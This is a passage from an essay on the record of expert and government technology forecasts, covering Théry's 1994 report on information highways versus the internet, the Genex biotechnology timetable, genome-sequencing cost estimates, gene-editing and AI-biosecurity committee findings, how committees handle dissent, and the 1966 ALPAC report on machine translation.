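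The Bangemann group disagreed sharply with Théry about who should build the highways. Théry thought they would not get built without a major strategic effort by France Télécom, though he did not ask for its monopoly to continue. Bangemann's executives urged governments to end telephone monopolies quickly and leave the investment to private companies, without subsidies. But they largely agreed with him on technology. They wanted ATM as the backbone of Europe's information society and cited Minitel as encouraging evidence that Europeans would pay for services on a screen. *Building Blocks* (Attardi, 1995), a short outline of the group's scheme, listed the internet as a new basic service, alongside email and file transfer. The group thought the internet was too big and growing too fast to ignore, but complained of serious security problems.

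Two sets of advisers from established industries disagreed about monopoly but made nearly the same technical forecast, which suggests that Théry's preference for ATM came from more than loyalty to France Télécom. Telephone companies and their suppliers had spent years on ATM, and it solved the problem they knew best, guaranteeing the quality of a call.

The Canadian government's industry department hired as consultants Elisabeth Angus, who worked for a telecommunications consultancy, and Duncan McKie, who worked for a polling firm. *L'autoroute canadienne de l'information* (Angus and McKie, 1994) drew on interviews and focus groups held between December 1993 and February 1994. They spoke to the companies that ran networks and to people who used them or wanted to, in schools, libraries, hospitals, community groups and small businesses.

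Many of these users cared less about the coming multimedia highway than about getting affordable email and internet access straight away. Angus and McKie described a continuing dispute over whether to let businesses trade on the internet. Ontario's regional network forbade commercial use, while Nova Scotia's sold its services to companies. But they thought the argument was largely out of date. According to the Internet Society, a body that promotes the network, 51 per cent of subscribers in 1993 belonged to commercial organisations and only 29 per cent to research organisations. A participant in Winnipeg described a software company whose orders had risen from 1,500 to 4,500 in eighteen months of using the internet, and a bookshop that had put its list of 4,500 titles online. Some business representatives worried about security, as Théry did, but most thought a public data network good enough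 for many, perhaps most, of the things they already did.

Focus groups are a poor sample, and the Winnipeg story is second-hand. The 51 per cent is better evidence because it records what organisations had done, regardless of whom the researchers chose to ask. It also counts against Théry's line about commercial services more directly than any opinion could. The internet's design may not have suited companies, but they were already on it. The consultants had finished their interviews by the month Balladur wrote his letter. Their report, which exists in French, is dated May 1994, two months before Théry's deadline.

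In the United States, the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, published *Realizing the Information Future* in 1994. The committee's chair was Leonard Kleinrock, whose laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles had hosted the first node of the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. Another member, David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had led the development of the internet's protocols in the 1980s. The committee proposed an "Open Data Network", modelled on the internet, in which one simple common service would carry data for every application over any underlying physical network, whether copper, fibre, radio or ATM.

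With that design, the internet can run on top of the highways, so nobody has to choose between them. Angus and McKie likewise described the internet as a network that rents its circuits from telephone companies, and remarked that most users neither know nor care what lies beneath it. Théry defined the highways as fibre infrastructure and then asked whether the internet could do their job, treating a set of rules for exchanging data as if it were a competing set of cables.

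### Whose opinion counts as expert

The American committee was hardly neutral, since people who had built the internet were recommending a network modelled on it, much as the man behind Minitel recommended building on Minitel. A minister comparing the two reports in 1994 could not have told from the membership lists which would prove right. The survey that the White House cited on general AI had the same weakness, because many of its replies came from general AI conferences. In both cases, the choice of whom to ask influenced the answer.

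This makes it hard to classify Théry's mistake. If the relevant experts were telecommunications engineers, his report repeated their error, which leading companies across Europe shared. If they were the researchers who designed computer networks, the mistake looks like a case of officials lagging behind experts. Théry reports no survey that covered both groups, and neither do the other three.

Asking established companies does have advantages. Théry could report that France Télécom had invested 31 billion francs in 1993, including 5 to 6 billion on copper lines to customers. He calculated that spending 10 billion a year on fibre would add only 5 to 7 billion to the budget, because the company would save on copper. Outsiders would have struggled to produce that estimate. He also foresaw online shopping, remote work, digitised libraries and video calls, most of which did arrive, though over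 the internet. Incumbents seem to have been reliable on what their own networks would cost and what customers might want to do with them, but unreliable on whether another network could provide those services.

### The correction in France

In his February 1997 report to the French parliament's office, Laffitte warned that change was so fast that even experts often underestimated it. His example was digital broadcasting, which most of them had said was a long way off, though he noted that an earlier report from the same office had been an exception. By 1996, viewers in Europe could choose from more than 150 digital channels.

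One example is weak evidence for a claim about experts in general. The White House council later chose the opposite kind of example, listing only cases in which AI had arrived later than predicted. Laffitte's warning also would not have helped Théry much, because Théry was mainly wrong about which network would win. A general rule that technology arrives sooner than experts say would have led him to expect ATM even earlier.

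Laffitte admired the decision to launch Minitel but was harder on the service than Théry had been. He used the rule that computing capacity doubles every eighteen months at a constant price. Over fifteen years, that is ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000, so equipment that had cost 5 million francs in the early 1980s cost about 5,000 in 1997. Minitel had barely changed in that time. He roughly estimated that its customers could have been paying a tenth of the price for a service a hundred times better, and he blamed the monopoly. He thought it unproven that Minitel had slowed France's adoption of computers, as some people claimed.

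He also complained that the state acted slowly on reports. The government had invited proposals for trial projects in November 1994, and two years later many of the projects had barely begun and others had not started.

Another report to the prime minister followed that year. In *L'Internet*, Patrice Martin-Lalande, a member of parliament, proposed a national information campaign called "L'Internet pour tous" (the internet for everyone), an email address for every student, and a tax reduction for households that bought a computer able to go online. He kept some of Théry's ideas, repeating the aim of equal access for all citizens, suggesting that people could read their email on the six million Minitel terminals already installed, and recommending that Minitel's billing system be carried over to the internet.

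Martin-Lalande also repeated several of Théry's complaints. Transactions and messages were poorly protected, connections were slow, and breakdowns were becoming more frequent and more serious. A computer cost households 8,000 to 12,000 francs, not counting the modem, the subscription and the phone calls. In 1994 Théry had used such faults to argue that the internet could not become the main network, whereas Martin-Lalande listed them as obstacles for the government to help remove.

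A rough comparison of the two 1997 reports suggests that permanent staff probably do not explain the change in French official opinion. Laffitte wrote for a standing parliamentary office, but Martin-Lalande, who went further in promoting the internet, was one person commissioned by a prime minister, as Théry had been.

New evidence explains a little more, since Martin-Lalande could point to French companies selling online, which Théry had not done. Dégriftour, a discount travel seller, had taken about 8 million francs through its site since early 1996, compared with its turnover of 297 million and Minitel's 7 billion. By revenue, the measure Théry had used, the internet would still have looked like a minor business in 1997. The stronger evidence, that companies already made up half of the internet's subscribers, dated from 1993.

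The internet's growth abroad best fits the change in view between Théry's report and Martin-Lalande's. Théry's two pages on the internet do not mention the World Wide Web. In March 1997, Martin-Lalande counted 7,000 sites in French against 175,000 in English, and quoted a consultancy's estimate that Europe had lost a million jobs by lagging in information technology. By then a French politician could see that the internet had grown despite its technical faults, and that France was missing a large foreign market.

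The assignment had also changed. Balladur had asked Théry what kind of highways France should aim for, while Martin-Lalande's task was to get more people in France using the new technologies, which made a favourable view of an existing network more likely. The growth of the market probably prompted this change, so the two explanations are hard to separate. If the Canadian and American reports mark the point at which people who worked with the internet had come to see it as a general-purpose network, French official advice took about three years to catch up.

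## Where biotechnology reports got their dates

In its 1981 study of genetic engineering, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published under its own name a timetable for new products that came from a company in the business. By contrast, Gérard Théry, who came to the internet after a career in telephones, signed his own report.

### A timetable from Genex

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981) covers drugs, chemicals, food, crops and livestock. One appendix estimates how many years it would take before genetically engineered microbes could make each of more than 100 products on a commercial scale. Nearly every table in the appendix is credited to Genex Corp., a young firm that did genetic engineering research for larger companies. The office listed Genex among its major contractors.

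Eight Genex scientists made the estimates. They judged whether anyone could engineer a microbe to make the product, when that would work in a laboratory, and whether it would be profitable. They expected fermentation (growing microbes in tanks) to cost 66 cents per pound of product in five years, 44 cents in ten, 32 cents in fifteen and 24 cents in twenty, and they assumed that manufacturers would usually charge double their costs. A bulk chemical could therefore be in production within five years if the laboratory work took no more than two years and the chemical already sold for at least $1.32 a pound.

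Aspirin sold for $1.41 a pound and went into the five-year group. Phenol, an industrial chemical, sold for 36 cents, far below the 88 cents the rule required for the ten-year group, but Genex put it there anyway. The scientists must have used judgement beyond the price rule, and they did not explain it for phenol.

The appendix is also inconsistent about regulation. It lists government approval among the factors behind the timetable, but three pages later it states that the timetable ignores delays in getting approval and building new plants. If the second statement is right, the dates show when a factory could start work, which may be years before anyone can buy the product.

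Regulators have since approved enough of these products for a comparison. In the table, Genex's intervals start in April 1981, when the office published its report.

| Product | Genex's date | First US approval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human insulin | 1986 | October 1982 | 3½ years early |
| Human growth hormone | 1986 | October 1985 | On time |
| Interferon, an immune protein | 1986 | June 1986 | On time |
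| Hepatitis B vaccine | 1986 | July 1986 | On time |
| Rennin, for making cheese | 1986 | March 1990 | 4 years late |
| Bovine growth hormone | 1986 | November 1993 | 7½ years late |
| Influenza vaccine | 1991 | January 2013 | 22 years late |
| Gene treatment for haemophilia | 2001 | November 2022 | 21 years late |
| Gene treatment for sickle-cell disease | 1996 | December 2023 | 27 years late |

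Genex did well on products that already existed in the laboratory. By early 1981, researchers had engineered microbes to make human insulin, interferon and growth hormone, and the office mentioned all three in its summary. Most of the remaining work was testing and scaling up. Insulin was furthest along, since volunteers had received their first injections in 1980. But Genex could hardly have dated insulin correctly, because the shortest interval it used was five years.

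The delay to bovine growth hormone, which makes cows give more milk, may not count against Genex's dates. Engineered bacteria were producing enough of the hormone for trials on cows in the early 1980s. Most of the delay came afterwards, during a long dispute over approval, and Genex had said in one of its two accounts that its dates did not include time for approval.

That excuse does not work for the treatments for inherited blood diseases. According to the appendix, no process for making them existed, and the only source it cites for the technical data on them is Genex's own proprietary information. The treatments that arrived also work differently from anything Genex could have costed as a fermentation product. For sickle-cell disease, doctors take out some of the patient's blood-forming cells, alter their genes and put them back. To predict correctly in 1981 when that treatment would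 arrive, a forecaster would have had to predict when several technologies would be invented.

The table makes Genex's projections look more accurate than they were, because it leaves out bulk chemicals, which have no approval dates. Genex projected that engineered microbes could make every product on its list more cheaply than existing methods within twenty years. In 2001 manufacturers were still making aspirin and phenol by ordinary chemistry, as they do today.

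Genex had a reason to be optimistic, since larger companies were more likely to pay for its research if they expected results soon. There is no sign that it deliberately skewed the dates. It called its cost assumptions extremely conservative, and it was too pessimistic about insulin. But outsiders had little chance of checking the dates, because much of the information came from earlier private studies and from talks with managers at more than 100 large companies, and Genex kept those sources confidential. Sixty reviewers commented on drafts of the whole report, but they could not have reconstructed the timetable from what the office printed.

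The office's own staff were vaguer about dates. Their summary listed broad classes of drugs that genetic engineering was likely to affect over the next 10 to 20 years. They also warned that interferon might earn tens of billions of dollars a year or far less, depending on how many diseases it treated. Regulators approved it in 1986 for one rare form of leukaemia, so Genex had the date right, but the product was much smaller than many people had hoped.

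Other publishers took up the material quickly. Paul (1981), in *Genetic engineering applications for industry*, reprinted four of the study's working papers, from Genex and two other contractors. In December 1981 UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, issued *The Impact of Genetic Engineering on Industry*, which credited the Office of Technology Assessment on its title page but did not name Genex there. A reader who met the same claims in the office's study and the UNIDO paper might have taken them for the views of two official bodies. The office also kept up its ties to the industry. The advisory panel for its later study, *Commercial Biotechnology*, included a Genex representative and the director of the 1981 project, who was by then at the stockbrokers E. F. Hutton.

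The office published no survey of geneticists, so it is hard to say how typical Genex's views were. Genex's scientists were working in the field and probably knew the latest results. The long misses therefore look like expert error, which the office repeated when it adopted the timetable.

### Two routes to $3 billion

The next big date in American biology came from simple arithmetic. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases, and sequencing means reading their order. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. In the mid-1980s, biologists began to argue about whether to read them all, and their estimates of the work varied enormously. A 1984 proposal from the University of California, Santa Cruz, suggested that 50 technicians could nearly finish in 10 to 20 years, for about $100 million. In June 1986 Walter Gilbert of Harvard, who had helped invent sequencing, estimated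 that the job would take one person 30,000 years. At another meeting that July, scientists repeated Gilbert's figure and added that better machines might cut it to 300 years.

The National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) came from a committee that Gilbert belonged to for a time, and it has his figure in it. A private foundation paid for the study. The committee asked two laboratories how much a skilled worker could sequence in a year. One, at the Medical Research Council in Cambridge, England, answered 50,000 bases, and the other, at the biotechnology company Genentech, answered 100,000. A worker cost a laboratory about $100,000 a year with supplies and overheads, so each base cost one or two dollars. At the faster rate:

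- 3 billion bases ÷ 100,000 bases a year = 30,000 years of work.
- 30,000 years × $100,000 = $3 billion.

The committee admitted that nobody had kept up the faster rate for long. At the slower one, the bill doubles to $6 billion.

The committee calculated its recommended budget differently. It assumed about 1,200 people at $100,000 each, or $120 million a year. Construction and equipment added $55 million, and another $25 million would pay for a store of DNA samples, a data centre, quality control and an advisory board. The total was $200 million a year, which again comes to $3 billion over 15 years.

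The first total is the cost of sequencing one human genome with the methods of 1988. The second would pay for maps of the genome, work on other species and, above all, better methods. The National Research Council committee advised against large-scale sequencing until those better methods existed.

The committee's schedule had three periods of five years. In each period after the first, laboratories would take on work five times as complex as before at the same cost, so by the third they would be doing 25 times as much. The committee wanted them to be able to sequence a billion bases a year by 2000. That would have taken 10,000 workers and $1 billion a year with 1988 methods, but 400 workers and $40 million with a 25-fold improvement. The whole plan depended on that improvement, which the committee called ambitious. The necessary technology did not exist, but the committee thought its outlines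 were clear.

Congress's assessment office was studying the same question and declined to give a finishing date. It held a workshop in August 1987, wrote to more than 150 specialists, and projected that annual costs would rise from $47 million in the first year to $228 million in the fifth. It projected no further because it considered later technology too uncertain. The specialists' estimates of the cost of sequencing a single base ranged from a few cents to several dollars, and some expected it to fall to 20 or 30 cents by the end of 1988, far below the committee's figure. The assessors had a better reason than most for leaving out a date, but their caution left Congress without an estimate of the total cost.

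### Why the genome project finished early

The US government started the Human Genome Project in 1990 and aimed to finish in 2005. The project's managers declared it complete in April 2003, more than two years early and under budget. In *The Human Genome Project*, three of them, Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, credit better enzymes and dyes, automated handling of samples, and new sequencing machines that needed much less human labour. In the mid-1980s a very well-equipped laboratory could sequence about 1,000 bases a day. By January 2000 the project's 20 centres were together sequencing 1,000 a second.

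Those are raw readings, and each stretch of DNA must be read several times to produce a reliable sequence, so the cost of finished sequence is a fairer test of the 1988 plan. That cost fell from $1–2 a base to about 9 cents in late 2002, an 11- to 22-fold drop, or more after adjusting for inflation. The committee had assumed a 25-fold gain, so it was roughly right about the technology.

The project finished early partly because its managers chose to go faster. The committee's 15-year estimate had already allowed for better technology, so that alone does not explain the early finish. In February 1999, when the centres had sequenced less than 15 per cent of the genome, Francis Collins, who led the work at the US National Institutes of Health, proposed completing a rough draft of the whole genome in spring 2000, 18 months ahead of schedule. That meant increasing output about tenfold within months,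 when attempts to do more than double or triple it in a year had nearly always failed. The centres agreed, and they finished the draft in June 2000.

Celera Genomics was formed in May 1998 to sequence the genome in competition with the public scientists, who feared that researchers might have to pay for access to the company's results. Collins and colleagues present Celera as one of several reasons for the change of pace. The committee could not have foreseen the competition because Celera did not yet exist.

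### When a target can count as a forecast

The year 2005 was a target, and managers had ways to speed up the work, so beating that date, like meeting Kennedy's date for the Moon landing, is weak evidence of foresight. Managers at the National Institutes of Health, for example, withdrew support from centres that fell behind.

The managers also helped decide what counted as finished. Their goal was to sequence 95 per cent of the gene-containing part of the genome to an accuracy of 99.99 per cent, which they exceeded. But in 1988 the committee had called the complete sequence the ultimate goal, and the 2003 version still had gaps, mostly in repetitive stretches that the machines could not piece together. Researchers did not publish a gapless human genome until 2022, 17 years late by the committee's definition of the goal, and even that one lacked a Y chromosome.

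Successful targets are also the ones people remember. Collins and colleagues list five large government projects from around 1990 with their expected completion dates, to show how cheap the Human Genome Project was by comparison. The Hubble Space Telescope launched in 1990 as planned, though a date for the same year is barely a prediction. The first large satellite of the Earth Observing System, due in 2000, flew in December 1999. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator due in 1999, when it was partly built. Space Station Freedom, also due in 1999, never flew under that design, and the International Space Station that replaced it received its first resident crew in November 2000. As forecasts, at least one of the five dates was badly wrong, and arguably two were.

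Still, the 1988 plan did contain a real forecast, that the amount of work laboratories could do for the same money would grow fivefold every five years. Nobody could decree that improvement, but it could be checked along the way from the price of sequencing a base. Readers of a programme target can look for an assumption like this and judge it separately from the deadline. Here the assumption held up well, but the deadline would have been a poor guide to when the 2000 draft or the gapless sequence of 2022 would arrive.

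### The first edited babies

In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies published *Human Genome Editing*, a report on techniques such as CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place so that the cell changes the sequence as it repairs the cut. The most disputed use was heritable editing, in which scientists alter an embryo, egg or sperm and the resulting person can pass the change to their children.

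The committee described heritable editing as a realistic possibility in the not-too-distant future but did not name a year. It thought scientists needed to do much more research before any clinical trial could be acceptable. Even then, it would allow trials only for serious diseases, where parents had no reasonable alternative, and under strict oversight.

In November 2018, 21 months after the committee reported, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Neither had a disease to treat, and doctors already had safe ways to stop a father with HIV from passing on the virus. According to Chinese investigators, he began recruiting couples in March 2017, the month after the committee's report.

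The committee was technically right, since 21 months is within the not-too-distant future. But a minister who read that much more research had to come first would probably have thought the first birth was years away. The committee was writing about when doctors could do this responsibly, and He did not meet that standard. The technical barrier to a careless attempt was already low, and what stood in the way was mostly law and professional restraint. Chinese researchers had reported editing human embryos in 2015 (they used embryos that could not develop into babies), and fertility clinics transferred embryos to patients every day.

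This is hard to classify as either official lag or expert error. The committee published no specialists' estimates of when somebody would first try, so there is nothing to compare with the outcome. It had set out to advise on how governments should control the technology, and forecasting misconduct was not an obvious part of that. But to a government deciding how soon it needed a law, the date of the first attempt mattered more than the date of the first acceptable one.

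After He's announcement, the American academies and the UK's Royal Society set up an international commission, which published *Heritable Human Genome Editing* in September 2020. The commission did not offer a date either, but recommended that nobody start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could make precise changes reliably and without unwanted ones, which it found they could not yet do. If they ever could, it recommended limiting the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no chance of having a genetically related child without the disease.

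The commission also proposed an international panel to review the evidence regularly, and a way for people to report work that broke the rules. With the panel, officials could learn that the science had changed without waiting for another full study. But the panel would still be judging when editing was safe enough, and an early warning of the next rogue attempt would have to come from informants. The reporting system was meant to close a gap that He had exposed, since several scientists abroad had known about his plans and had not stopped him.

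### What AI could not yet design

Another National Academies committee made firmer claims in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a March 2025 report on whether AI could help someone create a biological weapon. The committee found that AI tools could design fairly simple things, such as single proteins, including toxins, but were much less able to redesign an existing virus to make it more dangerous. No tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee thought the data needed to train one did not exist. People would also still have to make and test any design in a laboratory.

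In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, and Stanford University reported that AI had designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. As a precaution, they had kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the AI model's training data.

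The finding that no AI tool could design a new virus was therefore out of date after six months, at least for bacteriophages. At least one of the designs differed enough from its closest known relative to count as a new species under a common rule, which few readers in March would have expected so soon. The finding could still be defended on a strict reading of "from scratch", because the researchers started from a small, very well-studied natural virus and their designs kept its general plan.

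The committee's other points on the subject still held in September. The researchers had not designed a virus that infects people, and their result does not show that anyone could. Such viruses mostly have larger genomes, and they have to get past much more complicated defences. The committee's point about missing training data applied mainly to these viruses, and the new work did not supply that data. Laboratory work was also still necessary, since about 95 per cent of the designs failed and only testing showed which ones.

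The March finding was probably correct when it appeared. It describes the present, but officials deciding how urgently to act will tend to read "cannot" as "will not be able to for some time". The committee seems to have anticipated this misreading, because it advised the government to keep watching for new data sets and to reassess the risk when they appeared. Earlier versions of the AI model behind the September result were already public when the report came out, so the government could have been watching those.

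### Companies, extrapolations and committees

These sources of dates overlap. Genex was a company, but much of its timetable for chemicals was an engineering extrapolation from the falling cost of fermentation. The 1988 committee also extrapolated, and it took one of its two starting figures from a company, Genentech.

Companies know things that nobody else does, especially about products they or their competitors are already developing, which is why Genex's five-year dates for medicines were better than its longer ones. The accuracy of its dates seems to have depended less on its commercial interest than on how close the product was to its own experience. A university scientist in 1981 might well have been just as wrong about sickle-cell disease, which doctors had understood for decades but could not correct.

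Extrapolation works when the task is to do a known thing faster and more cheaply. Sequencing was such a task, so the 1988 committee could base much of its forecast on a price per base and an assumed rate of improvement. The same approach failed for Genex's chemicals, because the falling cost of fermentation didn't help when nobody had a microbe that could make them competitively. It would have been useless for heritable editing, where the first birth depended on one man's decision.

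Committees are good at judging existing evidence, and the 2017 and 2025 committees both described the state of the science fairly well. They were less helpful about timing, since one used a phrase that could mean two years or twenty, and the other reported a current limit without indicating how long it might last. A committee could avoid both problems by naming the result that would change its mind, as the 2020 commission did with its technical test.

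The sources also differ in how easily a reader can update them. In 1995, anyone could have recalculated the 1988 total using the current price per base. Genex had never published the reasoning behind its sickle-cell date, so nobody outside the company could have updated it.

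## How committees turn expert disagreement into one finding

Specialists on committees like those that wrote the gene-editing and bioweapons studies can hold quite different views about when something will happen. Which of those views are published depends partly on the committee's rules for reaching agreement.

On a committee of eleven studying a new technology, most members might expect it in 2050 or later, while the most optimistic expects it in 2032. Her forecast can get lost at almost any stage of a National Academies study.

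### From the statement of task to release

A National Academies study begins with a statement of task, which the executive committee of the National Research Council's governing board must approve. The committee's review often leads to changes and occasionally to a refusal, according to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*. The National Academies also decline work "for which an evidence base is insufficient". A question only about when a technology will arrive might fail that test, since most of the evidence is opinion.

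If the task doesn't ask for a date, the optimist can persuade her colleagues to petition to change the task. The executive committee examines petitions carefully, because a membership balanced for one question may be unbalanced for another. The 2005 handbook for committee members explains this, and the US Environmental Protection Agency reprinted the handbook in *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016).

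Next, staff collect names and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list, usually of 10 to 20 people. Sponsors can suggest members but not choose them. People with strong opinions can serve, and members speak for themselves, not their employers. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, COI, and Independence* bars anyone with a financial interest that the study could directly and predictably affect, unless the Academies declare the conflict unavoidable and disclose it. This rule may exclude some of the early forecasts, because people with shares in a company that is building the technology may be the ones who expect it soonest.

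The committee gathers information mostly in open meetings, and outsiders' written submissions go into a public file. It then deliberates in private, to keep sponsors and interest groups from influencing it. A reader can find out that an outside specialist gave the committee a date of 2032, but not why the committee set that date aside. The Academies' public notes on closed meetings list who came and which topics they covered, but not what was said.

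Individual members often draft chapters, but the whole committee is the author. The handbook tells members to seek consensus unless doing so would substantially weaken their conclusions, and adds that explaining a disagreement may be more valuable than agreeing on very little. Any member may publish a dissent. A 1992 study of research misconduct, for example, includes a *Minority Statement* objecting that the panel had not reached consensus on a definition of misconduct.

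Reviewers see the draft only after all the authors are satisfied with it. Under the National Academies' *Guidelines for the Review of Products*, they judge whether the evidence is sound, not whether they agree with the findings. They also check that the committee has considered other viewpoints and has said where a conclusion rests mainly on its members' collective opinion. The check for other viewpoints helps the optimist, but reviewers may hurt her case if they demand stronger evidence for an unusual date than for a familiar one. The committee must answer every comment but need not accept it, and one or two outside monitors decide whether the answers are good enough. The authors then approve the text again before it goes to the sponsor, which cannot propose changes.

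### What eleven people can sign

Suppose the committee's eleven members each name the year by which they think the technology has an even chance of arriving: 2032, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2045, 2050, 2055, 2060, 2070, 2080 and 2100. How many of them can honestly sign a finding depends on its wording.

| Sentence in the draft | Members who can sign |
|---|---|
| There is at least an even chance of arrival by 2050 | 6 |
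| There is at least an even chance of arrival by 2100 | 11 |
| There is at most an even chance of arrival by 2050 | 6 |
| There is at most an even chance of arrival by 2032 | 11 |
| Our even-odds years run from 2032 to 2100, with a median of 2050 | 11 |

If everyone has to agree, the committee can say only that the technology will arrive by the most sceptical member's date and won't arrive before the most optimistic member's date. The optimist can therefore veto a claim like the White House's "at least decades", but she can't get the committee to find that the technology will arrive by 2032. The committee may decide that a range of 68 years looks useless and leave out the date, which many readers will take to mean that nothing will happen soon.

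Every member can sign the last sentence in the table because it reports the members' opinions without requiring them to agree. It also keeps the 2032 date but omits that only one of the eleven members chose it. The Academies' review criteria allow such a sentence as long as the committee explains that it is reporting opinion.

### Concurrence and dissent

Members of an interagency council, unlike those of an Academies committee, represent departments, and a department that objects to a draft can hold it up until the wording changes. Vaguer wording is often the easiest way to settle the objection. An early date stays in the draft only if a department is willing to defend it. The 2016 White House report kept its earliest date in a footnote.

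Officials can also agree to print their disagreement. US intelligence agencies do so in their National Intelligence Estimates, joint assessments for the president and senior officials. In October 2002 they estimated that Iraq, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in the same document. It saw no persuasive evidence that Iraq had restarted a coherent weapons programme, so it declined to project a date. Inspectors later found no such programme, which showed that the bureau was right to reject an early date. The same rule would have let a minority print an earlier date than the majority's. But the printed dissent did not have much effect, as Congress authorised the use of force that same month.

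In *Minority Reports*, Dang (2023) argues that scientific groups that fail to agree should publish majority and minority reports together, as the US Supreme Court does. Dang thinks consensus tends to include only what every member can accept and to hide members' reasons. A minority report shows where the majority's evidence is weakest, and the prospect of one should make the majority more careful. Critics worry that minority reports would damage the group's cohesion and give fringe views a platform.

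Expert panels rarely publish dissents, even when they are allowed to. From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health convened expert panels on disputed medical questions and allowed minority reports. Dang counts three among more than 160 reports. The panels may have agreed, or they may have softened the wording until nobody felt the need to dissent, and we can't tell which from the count alone. The UN's AI panel has a broader duty to record scientists' disagreements as well as their consensus, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

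### Evidence that assessments lean towards caution

The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner studied three of the Academies' projects on diet and health in *Science on Stage* (2000). He compared the process to theatre, in which drafts and quarrels stay backstage and the public sees one agreed performance. In one of the projects, a committee revising the recommended daily intakes of nutrients wanted to lower some of the vitamin figures. Its reviewers objected, the review did not produce a compromise, and in 1985 the president of the Academy cancelled publication. The 1980 figures stayed in use until a new edition appeared in 1989.

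The best-known work on the direction of such errors concerns climate change. *Climate change prediction* (2013), by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, reviews studies that compared forecasts by the UN's climate panel with later measurements. In 2001 the panel projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3. Temperatures were in the upper part of the projected range. The panel's first report had forecast too much warming, but over-prediction was rarer than under-prediction. Brysse and her colleagues call this "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one because their profession values restraint. Fear of being wrong would not explain the pattern, since it should make people equally wary of errors in both directions.

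Their most detailed case is the panel's 2007 projection of sea level. Measurements had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models predicted. Because nobody had an accepted method for projecting what would happen next, the panel calculated what it could and assumed that the ice would keep flowing at roughly the same rate. It published a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with caveats. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Several of the panel's authors told interviewers that they had made the best judgement possible with the information available.

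*Discerning Experts* (2019), by Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, examines assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They found that assessors feel strong pressure to present a single shared view. In an essay about the book, Oreskes, Oppenheimer and the philosopher Dale Jamieson described a group in which most scientists think a quantity lies between 1 and 10, but a few think it could reach 100. Everyone accepts that it could lie between 1 and 10, so the group reports that range as its consensus and leaves out the higher estimate.

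Not all climate scientists accept that their field has been too cautious. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Alexis Berg of Harvard says that climate scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. Brysse and colleagues also concede that their studies cover a small share of all climate projections.

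### How far this applies to technology dates

The sea-level case is the closest match, because a committee assessing a technology with no accepted forecasting method faces the same choice. Members can guess, or they can write only about what they can calculate, which often means assuming that little will change. The 2017 gene-editing committee likewise gave no date for the first attempt.

The direction of the error is harder to generalize from climate to technology. The dramatic forecast is more warming for climate change and an early date for general AI, and an AI researcher who gives an early date also risks comparison with Herbert Simon. But Genex, which had a commercial reason for optimism, erred mostly towards early dates in its 1981 timetable. Avoiding drama pushes dates later only when an early date would be embarrassing. Climate forecasts are also easier to correct, because anyone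 can compare sea level with the projection each year, while a technology's arrival date is tested only once.

Committees have serious reasons to be cautious. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could form over the Arctic that spring. The late winter turned out warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that the public stops believing people who raise too many alarms. Dang also cites evidence that even modest scientific dissent weakens public support for environmental policy, so publishing the full range of opinion can reduce that support.

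A committee can try to protect its credibility by attaching a probability to an early date, since a one-in-ten chance by 2032 is not a promise. But the NASA scientists had said only that an ozone hole could form, and their critics attacked them anyway. Severe Arctic ozone loss did occur, in the winter of 2010–11. A stronger argument for including early dates is that credibility is useful because it lets scientists warn people, and a committee that always leaves out early dates never uses its credibility for that.

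### Machine translation in 1966

Two reports on computing contradicted optimistic specialists, and funders could act on them without waiting for a distant date. In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on machine translation, on behalf of his own agency, the Defense Department and the CIA. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The other members were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguists Eric Hamp and Charles Hockett, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation. Hockett left before the committee began writing its report.

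No committee member was still working on machine translation. According to *ALPAC*, Hutchins's 1996 history of the report, Hays and Oettinger had become disillusioned with the field's progress. The committee heard from active researchers, who disagreed. Gilbert King of Itek Corporation said that his company planned a translation service, with people correcting the output. J. C. R. Licklider of IBM and Paul Garvin of Bunker-Ramo said that they would advise their companies against one.

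ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) cites a reading test in which people using uncorrected machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. The Air Force's human-corrected machine translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words, against $33 for contract translators. The committee also did not find a shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

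The committee concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It thought a sudden breakthrough very unlikely, but its report included a letter from Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yngve agreed that the current output was useless without human editing, but he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible. He said it was anybody's guess how soon. The committee finished its report in August 1965, and the Academy published it in November 1966.

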